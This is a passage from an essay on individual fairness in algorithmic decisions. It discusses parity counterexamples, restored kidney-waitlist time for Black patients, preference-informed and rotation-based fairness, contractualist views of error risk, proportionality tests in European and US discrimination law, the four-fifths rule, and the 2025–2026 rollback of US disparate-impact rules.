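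Hertweck and colleagues then reject the rule with two counterexamples. In one, poverty caused by discrimination forces many mothers in a "green" group to live near polluting factories, so more of their babies develop a painful and often fatal disorder. A treatment before birth prevents it but causes monthly migraines, and a perfect test identifies who needs it. Suppose the test finds 20 cases among 1,000 green pregnancies and 10 among 1,000 "orange" ones. Equalizing treatment rates would mean leaving some sick babies untreated or giving healthy babies migraines. Parity would be wrong here even though the groups began with equal potential and the difference in their disease rates is unjust.

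The other example concerns drones that rescue people from a flood. The orange group mostly lives in a crowded city and the green group in thinly populated suburbs, because of harmless preferences rather than injustice. A system that saves as many people as possible sends most drones to the city, so an orange person might be ten times as likely to survive as a green person. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness favours equal chances here, although rescuers should balance fairness against the number of lives they save. They admit this example is less decisive than the one about treatment.

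Individual fairness fits both cases if the metric measures how much people's needs differ. Babies with and without the disorder are as far apart as possible on this metric, so the Lipschitz condition permits treating them at different rates. The flood victims are equally in need, so the condition requires giving them equal chances of rescue, and parity follows from the earthmover theorem. The examples therefore give little support to parity as an ideal in its own right.

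### The person passed over

Some defenders of affirmative action don't claim that the scores are wrong. After the US Supreme Court ruled against racial preferences in admissions, Hamza King defended affirmative action on the Blog of the APA in *Affirmative Action and the General Theory of the Second Best*. Colleges could instead recruit more widely or admit more community college transfers, which looks more like equal treatment because selectors don't have to prefer anyone. King argues that this resemblance is morally irrelevant, and that the justified policy is the best one available, however little it resembles the ideal.

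This argument answers critics whose only objection is that affirmative action is far from the ideal, but it does not show that affirmative action is the best policy available. That would require comparing how many disadvantaged students each policy helps and how much it harms other applicants. King also goes too far in calling the resemblance irrelevant. If treating two equally qualified applicants differently is pro tanto unfair, a policy that avoids doing so has an advantage.

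The complaint is clearest for a low scorer in T under fair affirmative action. He sees someone in S with the same score get an 8/9 chance of a better loan while he gets none. The lender can truthfully reply that he is no worse off than under the old rule, which also gave him no chance, but his complaint is about the comparison. Extending the 8/9 chance to all low scorers in T would break parity, because about 99 percent of T would then see the better offer, against 90 percent of S, and the lender would have to raise the chances of S again. If the lender treats equal scores equally, it reaches parity only when everyone has the same chance.

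The lender could also say that it is repairing a past wrong. This is a strong reply if the lender itself refused loans to the people it now favours, since they have a claim that the low scorer in T lacks. The reply is weaker if the only evidence of the wrong is group membership, because some members of S may have lost nothing and some members of T may have suffered a similar wrong for another reason. If offers are scarce, part of the burden also falls on high scorers in T who did nothing wrong. Parity may still justify the departure in a society where nobody can trace the damage person by person, but the low scorer in T would still have a complaint. That complaint would be much weaker if the remedy went only to people who could show a loss.

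### Waiting time restored to Black kidney patients

The American transplant network has carried out such a remedy. Doctors judge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which they calculate from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. According to the medical news site HCPLive, laboratories typically reported one value for Black patients and another for everyone else until 2021, because studies had found higher creatinine levels in Black people. The adjustment made a Black patient's kidneys appear healthier than those of a non-Black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026) puts the difference at about 16 to 21 percent.

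The adjustment for Black patients was enough to delay a transplant by years. Before starting dialysis, a patient needs an eGFR below 20 to earn priority for time spent waiting, according to CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado. A Black patient whose eGFR would have been 18 without the adjustment had an official figure of about 21 or 22, and so earned no priority. The adjustment was itself a correction to a metric for one group, based on an average, and it shows how such a correction can harm people in that group who don't fit the average.

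In July 2022, the network banned formulas that included race. Its board then voted unanimously to restore lost waiting time, starting on 5 January 2023, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. (UNOS, the United Network for Organ Sharing, is a non-profit that has managed the network for the government.) Hospitals had a year to search old records, apply for corrections and notify patients. According to OPTN, eligible Black candidates receive the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral formula.

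This is very different from giving every Black candidate the same bonus. *Race-neutral formulas show promise in kidney transplant wait lists*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 138 of the 236 Black patients identified on one hospital's list were eligible, and that those patients gained 619 days on average. A flat bonus of 619 days would also have gone to the other 98 and given too little to anyone who had lost more.

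Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published the main study of the policy's results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. They compared transplant rates among 181,314 candidates before and after the policy (HealthDay, 2026). By June 2025, 21,119 Black candidates had received extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years, according to BlackDoctor.pro's *Correcting Race-Based Kidney Equations Led to More Kidney Transplants for Black Candidates*. The total was about 51,000 years, an average of 2.4 years each, so some candidates had lost far more than the median. The average wait for a kidney is three to five years (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

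The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, according to Mass General Brigham, a hospital group whose researchers took part. This kind of comparison can't rule out other causes, and the ban on the old formulas had taken effect only five months earlier. But one would expect a rise when thousands of people move up a list that ranks patients mainly by waiting time.

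Other patients might object that they moved down the list. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told HCPLive that the increase had not reduced transplants for people of other races. That is reassuring about groups, but an individual patient may still have missed a particular kidney because of the correction. That patient has a weak complaint, because their earlier place on the list depended partly on an error about other people. If the metric compares how long patients have met the medical standard, the correction gives equal credit for equal time. Two patients who joined the list on the same day may now have different places on it, but this only appears to depart from individual fairness.

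A stronger criticism is that the remedy reaches too few people. Garimella says that getting onto the waiting list is still the main difficulty, and not only for Black patients. Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* concludes that changing the equation is unlikely to achieve equity while other inequalities remain. Eligibility also depends on old test results, so people who rarely saw a doctor may find it harder to prove how much waiting time they lost. Restored time also helps patients less when procurement organisations skip the list.

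The duty to make corrections continued after the first year. In June 2025, an OPTN committee paper (OPTN, 2025) proposed that hospitals keep written procedures for confirming patients' race, notifying them and looking for evidence of eligibility. More broadly, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race.

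A proposed class action accuses UNOS of prolonging Black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use the adjustment. UNOS has asked to leave the case, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals should calculate scores, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*. Doctors who relied on the standard formula in good faith may have an excuse, but that doesn't settle what anyone owes the patients. Crediting patients with extra waiting time can't help those who died before the correction, or give back the years others spent on dialysis before their transplants.

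## Departures that leave the affected person without a complaint

Patients who moved down the kidney list when Black candidates got back their lost waiting time had only a weak complaint, because their earlier places depended partly on an error. Some defenders of a departure go further and claim that the people it affects have no complaint at all. An applicant may prefer what she got to what similar treatment would have given her, she may get her turn later, or she may have faced only a risk that she couldn't reasonably refuse. These defences rely on claims about her rather than on benefits to others, so they fail if those claims are false.

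### Two adverts for two engineers

Suppose a website shows each visitor one job advert. Ana and Ben are equally good engineers, so the distance between them is 0. Ana wants a job near home, Ben wants one abroad, and the site has an advert for each. The Lipschitz condition requires the site to give them the same chance of seeing each advert. If each values the advert they want at 1 and the other at 0, a 50% chance of seeing each advert is worth 0.5 to each person. Showing both people the advert they want would be worth 1 to each, but it would violate the condition as much as possible.

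Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, defend departures like this one. They require that, for every pair of people x and y, there is some alternative set of chances P that x could have had, such that

D(P, My) ≤ d(x, y), and x likes Mx at least as much as P.

Either x's treatment must meet the Lipschitz condition when compared with y's, or x must consider it at least as good as some treatment P that would have met the condition. The same must hold with x and y swapped. For Ana, P is the certainty of seeing Ben's advert, and she prefers her own.

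The rule is looser for people who are less similar. Suppose Ana and Ben want the same advert, Ben is certain to see it, and the distance between them is 0.3. The site must give Ana something she likes at least as much as a 0.7 chance of that advert and a 0.3 chance of one she has no use for. If the distance were 1, what Ben sees would not restrict what the site could show her.

Economists have long used a related test called envy-freeness, under which nobody prefers another person's outcome to their own. Any procedure that meets either envy-freeness or the Lipschitz condition also meets the preference-informed rule, because P can be y's treatment under envy-freeness and x's actual treatment under the Lipschitz condition. Envy-freeness is too strict when everyone wants the same thing. At a university careers fair that Kim and colleagues describe, a student with much lower grades envies a stronger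 one who gets an interview with the employer they both prefer. This violates envy-freeness, but the preference-informed rule allows it if the metric puts the two students far enough apart.

A metric can't fully capture Ana and Ben's preferences, because a distance doesn't record which outcome each person wants. If the site put them 1 apart because their tastes differ, showing each of them the right advert would no longer be a departure from individual fairness, but neither would showing each of them the advert that only the other wanted.

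The gains from following preferences can be large. Suppose there are five adverts, each giving a benefit of 1 to a different fifth of the equally qualified visitors and 0 to the rest. The average visitor gets 0.2 under the Lipschitz condition, while everyone can get 1 under the preference-informed rule. Kim and colleagues prove that benefits under the two rules can differ by a factor as large as the number of possible outcomes.

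### Preferences shaped by poor options

Everyone can do badly under an arrangement in which nobody envies anyone else. Kim and colleagues prove this with an example that can also be applied to adverts. Half of a site's visitors are men and half are women, all equally qualified, and all of them want to see only a job advert, which earns the site 51 cents a view. A casino pays $1 to reach a man and nothing to reach a woman, and a diet company pays $1 to reach a woman and nothing to reach a man. If the site has to treat everyone alike, it earns most by showing the job advert, since either of the others would average 50 cents a view. The preference-informed rule lets it show men the casino advert and women the diet advert, and earn $1 a view. Nobody envies anyone, because both adverts are worthless to all of them.

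Kim and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker worried about this could add a minimum, so that each person does at least as well as they would under a chosen procedure that meets the Lipschitz condition. The claim that nobody has a complaint seems to hold only with this minimum. Without it, every visitor in the example can point out that similar treatment would have been better for them.

Even with a minimum, people's preferences may reflect how little they can choose from. Kim and colleagues take the available outcomes as given, but acknowledge this is a problem if those outcomes suit the majority or harm a minority. They borrow an example from Dwork and Christina Ilvento in which a site chooses between an advert for a well-paid technology job and one for children's toys. Under the Lipschitz condition, a qualified parent who would rather see toys has to see the job advert as often as an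 equally qualified person without children. Kim and colleagues find this too restrictive.

But suppose a mother ignores such jobs because every employer she knows of expects sixty hours a week and she has no childcare. She does prefer the toy advert, so the site can satisfy the rule without ever showing her a job. Philosophers call a preference adjusted to fit poor options an adaptive preference.

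Overriding her preference might not help her, since she can't use an advert for a job she can't take. Her complaint is mainly against whoever limited her options. An independent website can therefore rely on her preference more easily than an employer can. If the employer set the hours, it can't defend sending her only its low-paid vacancies by saying she prefers them. It should ask what she would choose if the better job came with hours she could work.

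A decision-maker may also misjudge people's preferences. Suppose a site shows an engineering job to 1,000 men and 100 women, and 5 percent of each group click on it. If the site measures interest by total clicks, it will count 50 from men and 5 from women, and may show the job to even fewer women next time. Kim and colleagues warn that a site may estimate a minority's preferences less accurately than other people's. Asking people what they want and letting them change their answer avoids some of these mistakes.

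### Taking turns at the top

Preferences can't excuse a difference in treatment when everyone wants the same thing, such as the top place in a list of search results. Only one person can have it at a time, but the site can rotate who gets it. Searchers look mostly at the first few results. In one model in *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018), the top result gets 52 percent of the attention and the fifth gets 3 percent. If the order never changes, a tiny difference in ratings can become a large and permanent difference in income.

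They therefore require that, over a series of rankings, each person's total attention be proportional to their total relevance:

(attention to x) / (relevance of x) = (attention to y) / (relevance of y).

Before each search, one method moves people who have had less than their share towards the top of the results, within a limit on how far the quality of the results may fall.

Biega and colleagues simulated about 20,000 searches using ratings of Airbnb listings in Geneva, Boston and Hong Kong. In some tests, they assumed that only the top listing gets attention. When all ratings are equal, each listing then comes top exactly once in a cycle of as many searches as there are listings. The real ratings were close enough to equal that, with loose quality limits, unfairness also fell almost to 0 once per cycle. Under the usual fixed order, unfairness grew with every search. In artificial data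 where relevance fell steeply from one person to the next, the method changed nothing unless the site let quality fall by more than half.

Rotation has an advantage over a fresh lottery for each search because it guarantees every listing a turn at the top. Geneva had 1,728 listings, and after 1,728 random draws about 37 percent of them would still not have come top.

Equal totals of attention can conceal unequal treatment. Suppose one dentist comes top when people search for "best dentist" and an equally relevant one comes top for "dentist malpractice". Both get the same amount of attention, but the second would rather not have it. Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *What's in a Query* that ignoring whether a search is favourable can make rankings look fairer than they are. They also recommend comparing the whole distribution of attention and relevance over time, not just the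 averages.

### Sharing out the mistakes

Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, apply a similar idea to errors. They consider people who face many decisions, such as families who apply to several schools or internet users who see many adverts. A person's error rate, E(x), is the chance that the procedure misjudges x, averaged over all these decisions. A procedure satisfies (α, β)-average individual fairness if there is some common rate γ such that, for a person x drawn at random,

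Pr(|E(x) − γ| > α) ≤ β.

For example, if γ is 0.10, α is 0.02 and β is 0.05, at least 95 percent of people have error rates between 8 and 12 percent. The definition needs no similarity metric, which removes the main obstacle to using individual fairness.

Kearns and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns from a sample of people and a sample of decision tasks. They prove that if both samples are large enough, the result will very probably be fair for new people and new tasks, with α at most six times as large as intended and β at most twice as large. It will also be nearly as accurate as the constraint allows. But the samples have to be enormous. Ignoring constants and logarithms, margins of 0.05 for fairness and accuracy require about 26 billion tasks.

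In their much smaller experiment, they treated 200 American neighbourhoods as the "individuals" and turned 50 census variables into yes-or-no prediction tasks. Tightening the constraint brought the neighbourhoods' error rates closer together but raised the average error. The algorithm did considerably better than replacing some predictions with random guesses. On 200 new neighbourhoods and 25 new tasks, error and unfairness were both higher, but the trade-off between them had the same general shape. Kearns and colleagues say their theorem guarantees nothing useful for so little data, so the result is encouraging evidence that the theorem does not back.

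A procedure can meet the definition by making more mistakes about people it used to judge well. For example, tossing a coin for every decision meets it by giving everyone an error rate of 50 percent. The definition also counts all errors alike, so wrongly refusing a pupil a school place counts the same as showing a shopper an irrelevant advert. Kearns and colleagues offer a version that equalises only the rate of wrongful positive decisions, or only the rate of wrongful negative ones, but it still doesn't distinguish small harms from large ones.

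Equal error rates don't prevent some people from being misjudged more often than others. If everyone has a 5 percent chance of being misjudged in each of 50 independent decisions, about 8 percent of people will never be misjudged and about 4 percent will be misjudged six or more times.

### Decisions that come only once

A later decision can make up for an earlier one only if it happens and matters about as much. Suppose two burglars did exactly the same thing, but a court sentences the first to four years and the second to two. The court can't make up for this by treating the first burglar leniently next time, because he may never commit another crime. Even if he does, a lenient sentence will not give him back the two years. Correct decisions about his taxes or his driving licence will not give them back either, even though they lower the average error rate of decisions about him.

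People may also leave before their turn. A Geneva host who gives up after 432 searches, a quarter of a cycle, has had only a one in four chance of coming top. Biega and colleagues say that their method can handle people joining and leaving, but they explain only how it places newcomers. Hosts may leave because they are still waiting and have no bookings. If the site then calculates fairness only for current hosts, its record will look better because the calculation omits those who left without getting their turn.

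People who appear least often wait longest for their turn. Biega and colleagues also tested their method on about 20,000 searches of a question-and-answer site, where each person appeared in relatively few rankings, and concluded that fairness there takes longer to achieve. A site that relies on taking turns should therefore compare the length of a cycle with how long people can wait.

### Risks that nobody could reasonably reject

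A defender of the court might say that both burglars faced the same risk of a harsh sentence before they knew which judge they would get. This replaces the argument about taking turns with one that resembles contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's objections one by one instead of adding up benefits, so a bank can't justify ruining one applicant by pointing to a gain of a few pennies for each of a million customers.

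Castro's *What's Wrong with Machine Bias* (2019) applied this approach to errors about people. His principle is that a decision-maker fails to respect someone's individuality by exposing them to a risk of misjudgement that they could reasonably reject. *People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea in reply to Hedden, who had used an example about labelled coins to argue that most group fairness criteria aren't necessary for fairness.

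Unlike a coin's label, which describes that coin alone, most risk scores rely on what other people did. Viganò and colleagues compare an insurer that sets a driver's price from her own record with one that uses the accidents of people of her age and sex. They consider the second practice pro tanto wrong because it doesn't treat her as an individual. Large benefits might justify it, but perhaps only if the harm from misjudgements is also proportionate across groups. They suggest that a group criterion such as equal error rates could specify which risks no group could reasonably reject. If someone couldn't reasonably reject the risk, the treatment would be fair to them even though it failed to treat them as an individual. Castro's principle is compatible with this idea but doesn't imply it, because the principle specifies only when a risk is wrong.

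Suppose a tool wrongly recommends jail for 4 percent of the harmless defendants in group A and 8 percent of those in group B, and an adjustment would make both rates 6 percent. Members of B can reasonably reject the present tool, because the adjustment would lower their risk without exposing anyone else to a risk as high as 8 percent. Members of A can't reasonably insist on keeping their 4 percent rate. But if the only possible adjustment raised A's rate to 8 percent and left B's unchanged, members of A could reasonably reject it, since it would harm them and help nobody. The test of reasonable rejection therefore supports equal error rates only in some cases.

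Castro later argued in *Just Machines* that equal error rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. He thinks they show only whether a rule applies impartially, and an impartial rule can still build on an unfair pattern. For instance, police arrest black people much more often than white people for many crimes that both commit at similar rates. If a court counts arrests as reoffending, its tool could have equal measured error rates and still be unfair to black defendants.

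### The person who bears the error

A group's error rate may be very different from the risk its individual members face. Kearns and colleagues describe a society divided equally into men and women and into blue and green people. A tool that jails every blue man and every green woman, and nobody else, has the same rate of wrongful jailing for men, women, blue people and green people, yet an innocent blue man is certain to be jailed. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) likewise recommends equalising the risks of error instead of the rates. It finds that a simple version of this principle conflicts with moral intuitions in some common cases, and proposes a causal version.

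The size of someone's risk depends on what we suppose they know. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) distinguishes between envy-freeness judged before people know their own characteristics and envy-freeness judged after. In the example, all innocent people face the same risk of one half before they know their sex and colour. Once blue men know theirs, they can reject the tool.

Contractualism doesn't rule out every imperfect procedure, because it compares alternatives. A person can't reasonably reject a rule merely because it harms her if every other rule would do as much harm to someone else. This holds even if an algorithm always gives the same answer for the same file, so that anyone who knew the algorithm and their whole file would know whether it would misjudge them. Suppose three equally accurate models would each wrongly refuse a different applicant. None of the three can insist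 on a model that refuses one of the others, but the applicant certain to be refused could ask the bank to choose a model at random, which would give each applicant a one-in-three risk.

The argument may therefore show that a person had no good objection to the rule without showing that she has none to what happened to her. *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse* discusses teachers who lost their jobs because of low scores from a system called IMPACT. Its errors may have fallen evenly across teachers, but a teacher is still wronged if her dismissal rests on a system she could not reasonably endorse. The same applies to a harmless defendant in jail. Even if she couldn't reject a 6 percent risk, she could reject a system that didn't allow any review of new evidence of its mistake, because a review would burden other people far less than jail burdens her.

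### What people accept when asked

Asking people whether they accept a departure can reveal objections that a theorist has missed, but it doesn't settle whether they could reasonably reject it, since they may have got used to unfairness or not understood the risk. Viganò and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Reuben Binns and colleagues on how people perceive automated decisions. Some participants accepted predictions based on a person's own past behaviour but objected to predictions based on other people's. Equal error rates across groups would not answer that objection, because the risk scores would still be based on what other people did.

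In a study by Jung and colleagues, 43 people compared COMPAS cases and varied a great deal in what they considered fair treatment. So even if most people accept a departure, the person it affects may not.

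## Tests that a justification must pass

A person who doesn't accept a departure from individual fairness can ask the decision-maker to defend it. A good reason for departing isn't enough, because it may not justify what the decision-maker actually did. The epidemic could justify the health office in calling people for vaccination in alphabetical order in the first week. It couldn't justify moving the mayor's cousins to the top of the list, or using the same list a month later, when the office had had time to organise a lottery. Courts often judge such defences and have developed tests for them.

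### Four steps in European and British law

In European and British discrimination law, an organisation can defend some kinds of unequal treatment by showing that its rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The defence covers age limits and neutral-looking rules that put one sex or ethnic group at a disadvantage. It generally doesn't cover an employer who openly prefers men to women. The organisation must satisfy the court on four points: legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balance.

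A legitimate aim is a real need that isn't itself discriminatory. Recruiting police officers who can chase a suspect counts, but pleasing customers who dislike older staff does not. British courts also do not accept saving money as a sufficient aim on its own.

A rule is suitable if it helps to achieve its aim. In 2010, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a German rule that stopped dentists from treating patients under the public insurance scheme after the age of 68. The rule was poorly suited to protecting patients from ageing dentists, because the same dentists could go on treating private patients. The court accepted that a different aim, sharing work between generations, might justify it.

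A rule is necessary only if no less harmful rule would achieve the same aim. The Spanish city of Oviedo refused to recruit local police officers over 30 because it wanted them to be physically fit. In 2014, the same court ruled against the limit, partly because applicants already had to pass demanding fitness tests. Those tests could exclude unfit applicants without excluding a fit 35-year-old.

Finally, a rule that passes the other steps may still do too much harm for what it achieves. In 2012, the UK Supreme Court heard the case of Homer, a police legal adviser whose employer had made a law degree a condition of the top pay grade. He would have reached retirement before he could finish one part-time. The court sent the case back to a tribunal, which had to weigh the rule's effect on people in his position against the employer's need for it.

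The law gives little guidance on how to do this weighing, so the last step still depends on how much weight fairness should have, which Broome, Rawls and Kamm disagree about. But the earlier steps can rule out many bad justifications without any weighing.

### Rules that cover too many people or too few

*The Equal Protection of the Laws* (1949), by Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek, gave American lawyers a way to describe how badly a rule fits its aim. They compared the people a law covers with the people who cause the harm it is meant to prevent. An over-inclusive law covers people who don't cause the harm, and an under-inclusive law misses people who do. The wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast was both. It was supposedly a precaution against disloyalty, but it covered many loyal people and missed disloyal people of German or Italian descent.

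In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down a milder example, an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended the law as a road safety measure, citing figures that showed police had arrested 2 percent of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18 percent of women. Even if arrests were a perfect measure of drunk driving, 98 percent of the men the law covered did not drive drunk. The law also banned only sales to young men, who could still drink the beer.

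If the similarity metric measures how likely people are to cause the harm, both over-inclusion and under-inclusion produce departures from individual fairness. For example, a sober man of 19 couldn't buy beer, but an equally sober woman of 19 could. Tussman and tenBroek were more tolerant of under-inclusion, because a legislature may have to deal with a problem one part at a time, whereas over-inclusion burdens innocent people. Their view is reasonable for laws that impose burdens, but when a law hands out benefits, leaving out people who qualify is usually the worse mistake.

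No general rule fits every case perfectly, and the usual arguments for having rules explain why people accept some misfit. American courts allow more misfit for some kinds of rule than for others.

### The American scale

When someone argues that a law denies them equal protection, American courts first ask what trait the law uses to divide people. That trait determines how strictly the courts review the law.

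| Level of review | Typical trait | The aim must be | The rule must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Age | Legitimate | Rationally related to the aim |
| Intermediate | Sex | Important | Substantially related to the aim |
| Strict | Race | Compelling | Narrowly tailored to the aim |

Under rational-basis review, the government nearly always wins. Massachusetts forced its state police officers to retire at 50, including Robert Murgia, who had passed a thorough medical examination four months earlier. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1976 because fitness tends to decline with age. It didn't require the state to show that its medical examinations were an inadequate substitute, whereas Oviedo's age limit failed for lack of that kind of showing.

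The Supreme Court, by contrast, has called strict review "the most demanding test known to constitutional law" (Department of Justice, 2025). In 2023, the court applied it to Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which both considered race in admissions. The universities said they wanted to train future leaders and expose students to a range of outlooks. Chief Justice John Roberts called such goals commendable but found them too vague for a court to measure. He also thought the racial categories too crude to serve those goals, since "Asian" lumped together South Asian and East Asian applicants, and it was unclear where Middle Eastern applicants belonged. He objected that, because places are limited, preferring some applicants counts against others because of their race, and that neither programme had a clear end point. Colleges may still consider what an applicant writes about how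 race has affected their life, if they judge the applicant as an individual.

The dissenting justices thought the goals were concrete enough, and accepted the trial courts' findings that race-neutral methods would not achieve them as well. Roberts's objection to vague goals has some force whatever one thinks of the result. We can't judge whether a policy with smaller departures from individual fairness would work equally well unless we can tell how far the existing policy achieves its aim. But colleges have many goals that are hard to measure, and the court doesn't usually ask them for proof.

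The American scale depends on the trait a rule uses, not on the size of the departure or the harm to the person. A college that favours the children of its former students may pass over a much better applicant, yet this preference doesn't trigger strict review because it doesn't classify anyone by race. The scale has good historical reasons, but the European approach is the better model for individual fairness because it lets courts consider necessity and harm even when the trait is as ordinary as age.

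### When a departure is unnecessary

Necessity can be made exact. Let A(M) stand for how well a procedure M achieves its aim, and V(M) for the size of its departures, by whatever measure the evaluator has chosen. M's departures are unnecessary if some other available procedure M′ has

A(M′) ≥ A(M) and V(M′) < V(M).

In other words, M is not on the frontier of possible trade-offs. Suppose a police force like Oviedo's compares three ways to recruit 100 officers:

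| Procedure | Recruits fit for the job | Applicants rejected in favour of someone no fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Age limit of 30 | 90 | 40 |
| Fitness test | 90 | 15 |
| Fitness test with a second attempt | 89 | 5 |

The fitness test makes the age limit unnecessary, but the second attempt does not make the single test strictly unnecessary, because it leads to one fewer fit recruit. British judges often ask a looser question, whether the alternative would compromise the aim unacceptably, and many people would say that losing one recruit in 100 is a small loss for ten fewer unfair rejections. Someone who insists on the strict version has to consider that trade-off when weighing the rule's benefits against its harm. If they don't, almost any departure could be justified, since the procedure already in use nearly always has some small advantage.

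A decision-maker can also cheat by building the rule into the aim. If the force says its aim is "a young police force", only an age limit can achieve it. The force should have to say why it wants young officers.

American employment law has its own version of this search. A hiring practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than another, as a minimum height requirement disadvantages women. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, tells employers in guidelines dating from 1978 to choose the procedure with less adverse impact when two are "substantially equally valid". The word "substantially" is sensible because a small difference in measured validity may be due to chance. If one screening model is right about 84.1 percent of 1,000 test cases and another about 84.0 percent, the standard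 error of each figure is about 1.2 points, so these results can't show which model is better.

An employer that trained only one model cannot justifiably claim that it had no alternative, because equally accurate models often misjudge different people and training a few more is inexpensive. The employer should report departures from individual fairness as well as group hiring rates, because a change that brings two groups' rates closer together can increase the number of equally good applicants it treats differently. In 1991, Congress prohibited employers from using one such method, adjusting test scores by race.

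### Changing the decision itself

People looking for alternatives usually consider only other ways of making the same decision. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that this is too narrow. He compares algorithmic fairness to "formal" equality, which means judging everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision, without considering how they came to be different or how the decision will affect them. "Substantive" equality requires considering both.

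His main example is the risk scores that American courts use to decide whom to jail before trial. A tool that never made a mistake would satisfy both group criteria in the dispute over COMPAS, equal error rates and scores that mean the same for each group. It would still recommend jailing a larger share of black defendants, because past and present discrimination has left black Americans in conditions that raise their risk of committing crimes. Jail before trial also makes conviction more likely and future employment less likely, so jailing these defendants would add to the disadvantage that raised their scores.

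Green recommends two kinds of reform. One reduces the differences between groups before anyone makes a decision, for instance by funding schools more equally. The other reduces how much people lose when a decision goes against them. In college admissions, this would mean creating more ways to live comfortably without a degree. For defendants, it would mean alternatives to jail. The fairness criteria still conflict mathematically, but the conflict matters much less if a bad score leads to a supervision meeting instead of jail.

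This enlarges the set of procedures that a necessity test should consider, but an alternative still has to be available to someone. A judge can't reform the schools before a hearing, but she may be able to release the defendant under supervision, and a legislature can do far more. A departure can therefore be necessary for the judge but not for the state, in which case the judge may be justified while the state still owes the defendant a better system. Green's approach also doesn't remove the need to choose between similar people, since alternatives to jail may be scarce too.

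### The four-fifths rule

Some organisations would like to avoid this argument by using a numerical threshold. The best-known one comes from the EEOC's 1978 guidelines. An employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If it hires 60 percent of male applicants and 45 percent of female applicants, the ratio is 0.75. Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but generally not a higher one. The threshold is a tolerance for departures from statistical parity.

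The guidelines allow exceptions to the four-fifths rule in both directions. A difference can count as adverse impact even when the ratio is above 0.8, if it is statistically and practically significant. An employer that hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.82, but chance could hardly explain a gap that large. Larger differences may not count if the numbers are small. A firm that hires three of ten men and two of ten women has a ratio of 0.67, but hiring one more woman would make the rates equal. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) describes the rule as intuitively appealing but finds many ambiguities in its definition and use.

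The result also depends on whether the employer compares pass rates or failure rates. If 98 percent of men and 90 percent of women pass a background check, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, but women fail five times as often as men.

Even a good ratio between groups' selection rates can't show that an employer treated individuals fairly. In December 1978, Connecticut gave a written test that state employees had to pass to be considered for promotion to supervisor. About 54 percent of black candidates passed, compared with nearly 80 percent of white candidates. The state then promoted 23 percent of all black candidates and 13.5 percent of all white candidates, so its overall process easily passed the four-fifths rule. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that this was no defence against black employees who had failed the test. The law protected each of them as an individual,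 so promoting other black candidates did not make up for excluding someone with an irrelevant test.

The rule is best used to flag low ratios for investigation. A high ratio does not show whether the employer chose the right people within each group or whether a better procedure was available.

### American disparate-impact rules in late 2026

The federal government is withdrawing from this area of law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In December 2025, the Department of Justice removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Other departments followed in 2026, including Commerce in April (Federal Register, 2026), Transportation in June (Department of Transportation, 2026) and Education in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

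In lending, a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed disparate impact from the regulations under the main federal fair credit law, as the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains. Many mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws have not changed, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

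In employment, the statute remains but federal support for it is weakening. In June 2026, the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* announced a legal opinion that the guidelines pressure employers to discriminate by race. According to the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. A claimant must show that the practice caused the unequal results and identify an equally effective alternative that would make them less unequal.

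The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, and aims for the change to take effect in January 2027. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) stresses that this would not repeal Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. Workers and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims, and employers would still have to prove that a challenged practice was job-related and consistent with business necessity. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal later went to the White House for review. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December. The EEOC (2026) has also proposed to stop requiring employers to report regularly on the race and sex of their workers, which would make disparities harder to find.

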